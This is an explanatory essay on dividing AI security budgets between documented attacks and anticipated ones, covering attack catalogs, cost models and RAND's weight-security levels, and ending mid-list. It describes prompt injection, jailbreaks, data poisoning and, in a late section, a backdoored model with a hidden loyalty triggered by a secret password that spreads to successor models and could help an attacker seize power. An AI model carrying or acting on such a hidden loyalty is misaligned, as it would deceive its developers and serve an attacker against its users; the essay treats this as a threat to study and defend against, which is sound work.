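# Should AI Security Budgets Favor Known Attacks or Anticipate New Ones?

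## What the choice is between

AI security protects AI systems, and the companies that build them, from people who want to steal the systems, corrupt them or turn them against their users. No developer has enough money or staff to guard against everything, so each has to decide how much to spend defending against attacks that others have already described or suffered, and how much against attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

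Take a developer with $20 million for security next year and five things to protect:

- its ordinary company systems, such as email, laptops, source code and cloud accounts
- the data on which it trains its models
- the weights, which are the learned parameters that make up a model (anyone who has the file can run the model)
- the model's behavior, including its refusal to help with certain requests
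- its agents, which are models with tools that let them send messages, run code or spend money

An engineer who spends the week installing patches has no time that week to invent attacks on the company's agents. Both jobs plausibly reduce risk, and the developer can't do all of either.

### Three levels of novelty

People usually describe this as a choice between "known" and "novel" attacks. Those two words cover three different situations.

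A known flaw is a specific weakness in a specific product that someone has publicly disclosed. An example in ordinary software is CVE-2010-4344, a memory error in the Exim mail server. An example in AI comes from Ray, a program that spreads computing jobs across many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that security scans left the flaw out because people disputed whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Attackers used it for seven months to run their own jobs on other people's machines. A known flaw can therefore remain unfixed, and the people at risk may not have heard of it.

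A new flaw of a known class is an undisclosed weakness of a familiar type, such as cross-site scripting, in which a website displays a stranger's text without cleaning it first and the visitor's browser runs any code the text contains. A programmer who makes that mistake in a new online shop creates a flaw nobody has seen before, but every security engineer knows the type. The AI counterpart would be a known trick in new wording, such as an instruction hidden in a shared document that makes one company's assistant forward private files.

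A new class of attack is one that nobody has documented, or that people have described only in theory. Rowhammer was one in 2014, when researchers showed that a program could repeatedly read some memory cells to change data in neighboring cells it had no right to access. Reviewing software for familiar bugs would not have found it, because the fault lay in the memory chips. Rowhammer is now familiar in the AI literature, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way to infer secrets from a machine running a victim's model.

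Prompt injection, the trick in the shared document, also began as a new class of attack. Steve Wilson founded a widely used ranking of risks to language-model applications, published by the security nonprofit OWASP. He told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks in the first edition, which came out three years before the 2026 one, were purely theoretical at the time.

Whether an attack counts as new depends partly on how attacks are classified. Attackers can now hide instructions in images, audio or video. The 2026 OWASP list treats this as prompt injection, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide to the list. A list with narrower categories would have recorded a new class of attack. Any count of new attacks therefore depends on how broad the categories are, and there is no agreed standard.

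### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and base rates

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner of a system did not allow. A CVE number, in the CVE Program's *Terminology*, is a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. A companion catalog lists types of weakness. The difference in size is large: Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, counted 226,000 vulnerabilities in March 2024, growing by about 25,000 a year, against 938 types. Just 130 of those types covered 94% of the vulnerabilities published in 2023 that came with enough information to classify. Nearly all of that year's new flaws, then, belonged to a known class. (The types are broad, though, and an unusual attack will often fit inside one of them.)

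The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy such as a patch, according to SecurityWeek. The catalog has grown to more than 1,370 entries, including the Exim error.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch for it is publicly available. The term refers only to timing, and the attack usually doesn't involve a new idea. The typical zero-day is another memory error or missing permission check, which makes it a new flaw of a known class. Figures on zero-days therefore don't measure how often new classes of attack appear, and they are not evidence for funding speculative research.

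A base rate is how often something happens in a stated population over a stated period. The choice of population matters a great deal here, and Mell and colleagues' method shows why. They start from public forecasts of the chance that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. For a whole class of flaws, they then work out the chance that attackers will exploit at least one member:

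P(class) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a class has 300 vulnerabilities, each with an independent 1% chance of being exploited. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real forecasts show the same pattern. On a day in October 2023, 95% of individual vulnerabilities had a forecast below 10%. But for cross-site scripting, a class with more than 25,000 vulnerabilities, the chance that at least one would be exploited was 100% in every week that Mell and colleagues checked over almost three years. A defender can therefore be right that attackers will probably ignore a particular flaw but will certainly exploit another like it.

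This calculation is impossible for new classes of attack because nobody has a list of the candidates. The best available substitute is a count of the new classes that appeared each year, but that count again depends on how attacks are classified.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Some of these attacks need only a chat window. Others need access to the training data or to the company's servers.

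- Prompt injection plants instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user or operator. It works because an application joins its own instructions and the outside text into a single input.
- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Here the attacker is typically the user.
- Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. One variant installs a backdoor: the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, for example a small square of white pixels in an image.
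- Evasion means altering an input slightly so that a model misjudges it. Researchers have made image classifiers take stop signs for speed limit signs.
- Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. When a rival trains a new model on those answers, people also call it distillation. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for recovering details of a model's design or parameters.
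- Weight theft is stealing the file of parameters itself. It may take nothing more exotic than a stolen password.
- Privacy attacks recover information about the training data. Colter and colleagues cite researchers who got more than 10,000 training examples out of ChatGPT for $200 in fees.

Any of these can also be an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense. A filter may stop every recorded jailbreak and still fail against the first person who studies the filter. In the terms above, that person has usually found a new flaw of a known class.

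### How an attack gets into the catalogs

Three catalogs do most of the documenting for AI, and they have different entry requirements.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attackers' methods against AI systems. According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS is based on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system to test it. Anyone can report an incident to MITRE through a public website, but few case studies have been published. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one, counted 31 accepted since 2020.

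A case study in ATLAS doesn't have to involve a criminal. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) searched ATLAS cases and other supposedly real-world examples for attacks outside academia by someone who meant harm, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. The examples often did not qualify. In one, researchers got malware past the Cylance antivirus product by adding harmless-looking text that the product trusted. They told the company, which responded with a fix.

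MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) has since made this easier to see by introducing three labels for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. That release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The catalog has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one project, along with a filter that sorts techniques by maturity.

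An attack can be documented without having been seen in malicious use. For example, a technique may be listed in a catalog of attacks but have worked only in a laboratory. Work on it still counts as anticipatory research, which is research on attacks that nobody has yet seen in malicious use. Two developers with identical spending could therefore report quite different splits between known and anticipated attacks, depending on how they classify such techniques.

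The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications works by a weighted vote. Until 2026 it rested entirely on the judgment of practitioners. For the 2026 edition the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs reports that the vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The two disagreed sharply in places. Practitioners put prompt injection first, while incident counts alone would have dropped it from the ten. With misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or other software then act on, the gap ran the other way: voters put it near the bottom and the incident record put it near the top. (Misinformation often involves no attacker at all, so the list is not purely a list of attacks.)

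OWASP says few clean cases of prompt injection reach public databases because "teams fight injection hard" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if victims seldom traced the damage back to a planted instruction. The incident data can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for spending.

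The third catalog is NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST. Its entries come from a literature review, the authors' own research and conversations with experts, so it can include attacks that have had no victims. It leaves out attacks on the computers that run the model, such as the theft of weights from a hacked server, which the authors assign to ordinary cybersecurity. Those attacks belong in general catalogs like MITRE's ATT&CK, although MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) show that it now includes AI-focused techniques too.

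### What the money buys

To defend against documented attacks, a developer pays first for patching and for a software inventory, since a team that doesn't know it runs Ray won't patch it. The developer also pays for access control, which determines who may read the weights and which tools an agent may call. Another expense is testing against known attacks, though much of the material is free. A prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter keeps a public collection of methods for leading models, and MITRE has written scripts that replay prompt injection against a company chatbot. The budget also covers monitoring, which includes logging who queries a model and looking for odd patterns. For most of this work, the team can tell when it is finished, for example by checking that a patch is installed or that a replayed attack fails.

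Money spent anticipating new attacks buys less definite things. Threat modeling means working out on paper who might attack, what they want and how they could do it. In exploratory red teaming, skilled people attack the company's own system without a script. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, for instance, hid ransomware inside the parameters of a public image-recognition model, and the ransomware ran automatically. Basic research addresses underlying questions, such as why a model obeys text that it should treat as data, or whether any defense can come with a mathematical guarantee. A year of this work can turn up nothing, leaving the developer unsure whether there was anything to find.

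Some spending protects against both known and new attacks. For example, restricting an agent to one customer's record limits the damage from today's prompt injections and from tricks that nobody has thought of. Such a measure is an attack-independent defense, meaning that it limits harm even if the defender hasn't identified the attack in advance.

There are three main views on how to divide the money. Raff and colleagues hold that most companies should use ordinary controls against likely, documented attacks, and pay for attack-resistant models only in the few cases that warrant them. Advocates of anticipatory research want to fund work on unseen attacks now because, as Vassilev and colleagues concede, most defenses for AI come without proofs and may fail against the next technique. Wilson, speaking for the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), would spend on enforceable limits to what the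 AI can reach and do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool it.

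## The case for putting documented attacks first

People who want to put documented attacks first generally accept that new ones will come, but they argue that most attackers have no reason to invent new methods while old ones still work. The strongest form of the argument has four premises.

1. Attackers use the cheapest method that gets them what they want.
2. Documented methods are cheap and still work.
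3. Fixing them brings a return that a developer can measure, at least roughly.
4. Money spent on speculative attacks leaves documented ones open.

If all four premises hold, a developer should spend its next dollar on defending against documented attacks for as long as cheap ones remain open. Once the developer has closed the cheap routes, the second premise is false for that developer and the conclusion no longer follows.

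Most of the published evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, and much of it concerns classifiers, such as spam filters, rather than chatbots or agents.

### What attacks cost the attacker

A model's gradient shows how small changes to the input would affect its output. An attacker who can compute it can search efficiently for a slight alteration that makes a classifier mistake a fraudulent web page for a real one. Many academic attacks work this way. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether criminals do the same.

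They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no such case. They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, which were left to human experts. The vast majority simply looked unlike anything in the training data.

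Two researchers examined 100 of the evasive pages and tried to infer the trick each one used. According to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the pages, the tricks included cropping (20 pages), leaving out the logo (13) and adding a background pattern (8). None of these requires knowledge of the model, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques are decades old.

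In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-place method because it was faster. Academic papers rarely account for an attacker's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

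The optimization may not be the expensive part. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the expense lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

An attacker who knows enough to compute gradients usually has easier options. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a medical scan so that a model misclassifies it as showing cancer. Anyone with that much access to a hospital's systems could more easily edit the patient's record.

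The argument is still current in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that watch network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. Blind changes to the traffic, which need no knowledge of the model, are much easier than attacks that rely on gradients or queries.

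Attacks on AI can still be common under this argument. The easiest attack on a chatbot is often a typed sentence, and prompt injection doesn't require computing gradients. The first premise implies only that simple attacks on AI will come before complicated ones, which is a weaker claim than "AI attacks are hypothetical" and much easier to defend.

### Old methods that still work

Raff and colleagues describe the harmless-text trick that beat Cylance in 2019 as a rediscovery, though it looked like a new kind of attack on AI. Researchers had published the same trick against spam filters in 2005 and proposed possible defenses over the following years. Cylance's developers would have gained more from reading that literature than from trying to imagine new attacks.

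Microsoft's AI red team reported something similar about newer products in a 2024 conference talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*. The team said that prompt injection gets all the attention but "traditional security failures are still top billing." Its examples included credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product and code execution achieved by jailbreaking Code Interpreter, a tool that lets a model run programs.

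Prompt injection is already a documented attack, so Microsoft's lesson is partly about which documented attacks to prioritize. Red teams also find the weaknesses that exist, which may differ from the ones criminals use. Breach statistics for ordinary software are better evidence of which weaknesses criminals use. The same talk warned that risks change as models improve. When GPT-4o arrived with audio and video, the team had to assess whether the model could form a romantic relationship with a user. A developer that works only from last year's list of attacks will miss such risks.

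### Measuring the return

For the third premise, Raff and colleagues offer a simple cost model, first circulated in 2023 and published in 2025. A company can train a "robust" model that resists altered inputs, but robust models usually make more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. Suppose every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

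z = A × p

When a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, making it robust is worthwhile only if doing so lowers its accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation doesn't include training. Raff and colleagues, citing work from 2018, say robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as normal training.

Equal costs are unrealistic, as they acknowledge. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation becomes

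z = rAp / (1 − p + rp)

With r = 100 and attacks still at 1% of inputs, the company should be willing to give up almost 48 points of accuracy. With one attack per million inputs, it should give up less than a hundredth of a point. The result depends almost entirely on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. A developer can estimate both for a documented attack from its own logs and other companies' losses. If nobody has seen the attack, p is a guess, and the developer can justify nearly any budget by changing that guess.

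Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks. By their account, six of the eight did not require a robust model. The costliest was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that validated invoices with facial recognition. The attackers impersonated other people with stolen photos and deepfakes and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and given them cryptographic keys. The two exceptions involved Cylance, whose product anyone could buy and take apart, and a facial recognition company that had exposed its code and training data through a misconfigured web service. In the second case, a robust model would have been a backup after basic security failed.

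Eight cases are too few to establish a rate, and all of them date from 2021 or earlier. Some of the reasoning is also out of date. Raff and colleagues doubted that anyone would bother to steal a model by collecting its answers, because building one would be easier. That makes sense for a modest translation model, but much less for a frontier model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

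### What speculative work crowds out

The fourth premise has the least evidence. None of these studies compares developers that divided their budgets differently, so none shows that exploratory research takes resources from patching. It probably does in a small team. Raff and colleagues cite a sample of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

There is better evidence that academic research often studies attackers with more access than real ones have. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They asked each person what outsiders could see or change in one of their projects, then compared the answers with the access that six well-studied attacks require.

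| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Projects that gave outsiders this access |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | Model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without that knowledge | Inputs and outputs | 34.6% |
| Data poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
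| Inferring general properties of the training data | Model parameters | 4.8% |

The papers' specific assumptions matched the projects even less well. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, which was uncommon among the projects. In most papers on evasion without knowledge of the model, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only about 5% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Much larger groups allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or unlimited queries.

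A deployed model is also part of a larger system. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the upper ones stopped most attacks, often without machine learning. An attacker had to get past all four and might never learn which layer had caught the message.

These results are a good reason to discount many laboratory attacks, but not to ignore the whole field. Grosse and colleagues found that each of the six attacks was possible against some of the projects. Almost half of the respondents also fine-tuned third-party models, so a poisoned model could reach them without anyone tampering with their data. The survey left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT. A company that runs a public chatbot takes queries from nearly anyone, which puts it in the exposed third of the table.

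Governments and funders have limited attention as well as limited money. By 2026, "AI security" often meant stopping foreign states from stealing frontier models. That is a real problem, but better security at a few leading labs doesn't protect a hospital or bank whose assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email. It also doesn't stop malicious models on public repositories from running code on the machines of people who download them. If governments and funders treat theft by states as the whole subject, they may put too little effort into stopping attacks that already affect deployed systems.

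But that argument is mainly about which assets to protect, which is not quite the same as choosing between known and new attacks. A state could steal a model's weights with a phished password, so a lab that spends heavily on access control to prevent this is defending against a documented attack. The lab's budget probably wouldn't have gone to the hospital anyway.

### Attacks that nobody detects

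The main objection is that defenders can document only the attacks they detect. Crude attacks leave traces, while a sophisticated one may succeed unnoticed, so the record will make attackers look less sophisticated than they are.

The phishing study is open to this objection because its sample consisted of pages that the detector was unsure about, which excluded any page that had fooled it completely. Even for the sampled pages, the researchers could only infer what the attackers had done. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)." Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were unusable.

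Attack records understate the share of new methods if defenders detect them less often than documented ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 recorded attacks used documented methods and five used new ones. If defenders detect 80% of the documented kind and only 10% of the new kind, the actual totals are about 119 documented attacks and 50 new ones. The share of new attacks rises from 5% to about 30%, but documented methods still account for most attacks. With the same recorded split, new attacks would be the majority only if defenders were more than 19 times as likely to detect a documented attack as a new one.

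An attack's effects are harder to hide than its method. A bank notices that money is gone even if it can't tell how the thief got in. Random audits also catch attacks by their effects. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully rechecking a random sample of a model's decisions, which exposes a wrong answer whether or not anyone recognizes the attack behind it. If 3,000 sampled decisions contain no errors, the true rate of successful attacks is, with 95% confidence, below about one in 1,000. A developer who suspects that unseen attacks exist still doesn't know which ones to prepare for. If anything, the suspicion is a reason to pay for better logging and forensics.

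I think these replies work fairly well for fraud and much less well for espionage.

A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no audit of the model's answers will reveal the theft. Spies also value secrecy, so they may choose an expensive method that nobody is watching for over a cheaper one that is more likely to get them caught.

### Where attackers go next

A second objection is that fixing a documented attack may only lead attackers to switch methods. Raff and colleagues partly agree, writing that if a company improves only its standard security, attacks on the model itself "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector."

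Displacement can still be a gain, because the next method normally costs more. Suppose 100 attackers use a trick that costs $1,000, and the best alternative costs $20,000. If 70 of them expect to earn less than $20,000, they give up when the developer blocks the trick. The other 30 switch. If the new method does the same damage per attacker, losses fall by 70%. If it does four times the damage, losses rise by 20%. In general, a fix pays when

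N₁H₁ − N₂H₂ > F

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of attackers before and after the fix, H₁ and H₂ are the average harm each one does, and F is the cost of the fix. A developer may also gain if the new method is slower or easier to detect.

Blocking a known attack gains nothing when attackers can switch to another with almost no effort. If a developer blocks one wording of a jailbreak, an adaptive attacker may need only a few minutes to find another. Fixes that cover a whole class of attack are worth more than fixes for a single example because they force attackers to change more of their approach. Sometimes attackers just change victims. If an attacker gives up on one company and robs its neighbor, the first company avoids the loss but society is no better off.

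How soon attackers run out of easy methods depends on who they are and what they stand to gain. Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for governments, banks and commercially successful suppliers of models that other companies build on. They advise these organizations to catalog plausible attacks on their models and make the most exposed models robust, in addition to using ordinary controls. Leading AI developers are such suppliers, so even Raff and colleagues, who favor ordinary controls, would have them spend something on defending against attacks they have not yet suffered.

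## The case for studying attacks before they happen

Advocates of anticipatory research think developers should spend substantial money studying attacks that nobody has yet carried out. They make four independent arguments: some losses are permanent, some defenses take years to build, capable attackers save their best methods for the most valuable targets, and AI is too new for a lack of past attacks to be strong evidence of safety.

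### Losses that nobody can undo

A company that loses money to fraud can tighten its checks and perhaps get some of the money back, so waiting for the first case is a reasonable way to learn which attacks matter. Waiting is a bad way to learn about the theft of a model's weights, because the thief can copy the file endlessly and the developer can't cancel it like a stolen password.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research institute that works on national security, examines how to protect that file. By RAND's count, the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked irreversibly. Running a stolen model is also cheap. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

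Research ideas are even harder to recover. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Some control also remains after a leak, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model at scale.

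The irreversibility of weight theft is a reason to protect the weights, but not by itself a reason to study new attacks. Weights stolen with a phished password are lost just as permanently as weights stolen through an unknown flaw in a chip. Irreversibility favors anticipatory research only once a developer has closed the documented routes, or when closing the undocumented ones will take a long time.

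### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to eavesdropping on a computer's emissions and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Eight were probably feasible only for states.

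Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic encryption of the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
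| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Level 4 required confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND called Level 5 "currently not possible" and wanted new devices that would hold the weights and answer only a narrow set of requests. RAND excluded solutions that needed novel research, so most of the missing work was engineering.

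The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Defenses that take years

If a defense takes four years to build and the developer starts after the first attack, its models are exposed for four more years. RAND generally advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises an organization that needs to move up several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures at once, alongside the basic ones.

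The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is trying to do this for level 5. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only requirements with long lead times. It is designed for defense against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The aim is to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let a lab put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

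Research on attacks against chips has to start early because new security features take years to develop. A lab that waits until a chip is finished can no longer influence its design. Level 5 requires AI chips that can deny the host computer access to their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip designs don't account for physical attacks.

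Starting early means deciding before the evidence is available, and some of those decisions could be expensive mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can protect long-distance links between sites from a state. If no one can, labs would have to carry large transfers between their most secure sites on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several locations. That would be a costly problem for a lab that had already built scattered data centers.

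Progress since 2024 has been patchy. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. In December 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) covered a report that OpenAI and Anthropic lack sufficient protection against state-backed hackers. The underlying security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), who cites the Financial Times in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

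Anthropic disputes this, saying RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its risk report that August, Anthropic described state attackers with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer could stop them.

Developers may not be able to reach level 5 alone. RAND expected them to need help from the national security community. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

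### Methods that attackers save

The case for documented attacks assumes that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. For a state, that may be a method nobody else knows about. RAND points out that a state has already paid to develop such methods, so using one again costs little. The larger cost is the risk that a defender will notice the method and make it useless. A state should therefore use a secret method when

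V > c + qW

where V is the value of the target, c is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that using the method exposes it, and W is the value of its future uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation costs $1 million, the risk of exposure is 10%, and future uses are worth $50 million. The method is then worth using only on targets worth more than $6 million. Few company chatbots would qualify. A model like Google's Gemini Ultra, which reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, easily would.

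Records of attacks on ordinary companies would then contain few secret methods even if states had many. Nevo and Lahav (2025), who co-wrote the RAND report, give a historical example in their talk *The AI Security Landscape*. Computers emit electromagnetic radiation, which an eavesdropper can analyze to learn what the computer is processing. Most people learned of this in 1985, when a researcher named Van Eck published it, but many states had been using the technique since the Second World War.

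States also have sources of new flaws that other attackers lack. According to Nevo and Lahav, Chinese law requires anyone with a presence in China to quickly report newly discovered zero-days to the government, which passes them to its offensive hackers.

But a state has no reason to risk exposing a secret method if an ordinary one will do. If the leading labs are at or below level 3, ordinary methods may be enough to steal from them. The argument for studying new attacks is strongest for a lab that has already closed the documented routes, but it gives that lab little guidance on what to study. The radiation example is good evidence that secret methods exist, but it doesn't show what they are today.

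### A short record

Suppose that five developers have each held valuable models for three years, with no known theft of weights in those 15 developer-years. If the annual chance of theft were 18% per developer, there would still be about a 5% chance of a record that clean (0.82¹⁵), so the record can't rule out a risk that high at the usual 95% confidence. If developers detect only a quarter of thefts, the true annual risk could be as high as 72%. These numbers are invented, but real ones would have the same problem. Early years are also a poor guide to later ones because the models keep getting more valuable.

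Distillation shows how quickly the record of known attacks can change. RAND included it in 2024, when most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. By September 2026, US agencies were accusing six China-based firms of using it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). One correct prediction doesn't establish a good forecasting record, since other predicted attacks may never happen.

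When the record is short, never having seen an attack is only weak evidence that it is unlikely, but the record is equally compatible with a threat that never materializes. Developers should use longer records from elsewhere where they exist. States have been stealing secrets from technology companies for years, so there is precedent for the theft of model weights. There is no similar history for a model that secretly works for someone else.

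### A model with a hidden loyalty

Data poisoning might be able to give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it does its job normally while also serving the person who poisoned it. The attacker could be a foreign government with skilled hackers, an employee of the AI company, an AI system with goals of its own, or some combination. The attack could take several forms:

- The model pursues the hidden goal all the time, without any trigger.
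- The model pursues it only after seeing a secret password.
- The password simply removes the model's refusals, so that it obeys whatever comes next. This is less dangerous but may be much harder to prevent.

The danger depends on the model doing AI research. A disloyal model that helped train its successors could make them loyal to the attacker too. Eventually all the company's advanced systems might serve the attacker, who could use them to seize power. In the password version, an insider could hide the password in the company's code, and each copy of the model that read the password could pass it on to other copies.

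For this attack to work, five conditions would have to hold. AI would have to match human experts at AI research and do nearly all of it. The attacker would have to get poisoned data into training. The model would have to learn a complicated goal rather than a simple trigger, hide it from audits, and pass it on. In experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to install backdoors, but only simple ones. Nobody knows how likely each condition is, but if they were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%.

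The first condition may be met soon. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Proponents argue that studying hidden loyalties now would give defenders time to improve detection methods and learn when the attack first becomes feasible. Audits could probably catch a disloyal model today, but more capable models may be better at keeping secrets. The research could also show which slow precautions to start early. If defenders can succeed only with a complete, tamper-proof record of the training data, companies need to start building the record-keeping system well before the threat is real.

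In the proposed experiments, a blue team chooses its data filters and audits and then freezes them. A red team then tries to poison a model so that it passes the audits but misbehaves once deployed. If the red team fails, it gets help, such as more poisoned data, knowledge of the filters, or access to the model's internals partway through training. If it succeeds, its attack is frozen and the blue team looks for a fix. In one proposed test, defenders who don't know the attacker's password plant ten of their own, train the model to ignore them, and check whether the unknown password has stopped working too.

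How much these experiments can help depends on a company's other precautions. One proponent suggests this rough split of new research effort:

| What the company does | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Audits models, prevents anyone from swapping them, and records all training data | 40% |
| Audits models and prevents swapping, but keeps no such record | 55% |
| Only audits models | 5% |

The middle case gets the most because companies are likely to be in it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and because poisoning is easier there. The last case gets almost nothing because replacing the deployed model with a doctored copy would be easier than poisoning. Leading companies may well be in the last case today, and if so, their first defense against this very speculative threat is ordinary access control.

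Filtering the data is not yet a reliable alternative. Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection of malicious training data an open research problem. Their standard requires labs to isolate outside data until it has passed automated checks and human review, and to invest in better detection.

### How few people work on these problems

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a staff member who tried to count the people in this field. Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, gives a personal view rather than the funder's position. The shortlist has five problems:

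- protecting models from theft and tampering
- preventing unauthorized use
- verifying what computing hardware is being used for
- getting work safely from AI systems that a company doesn't trust
- catching AI systems that run without permission

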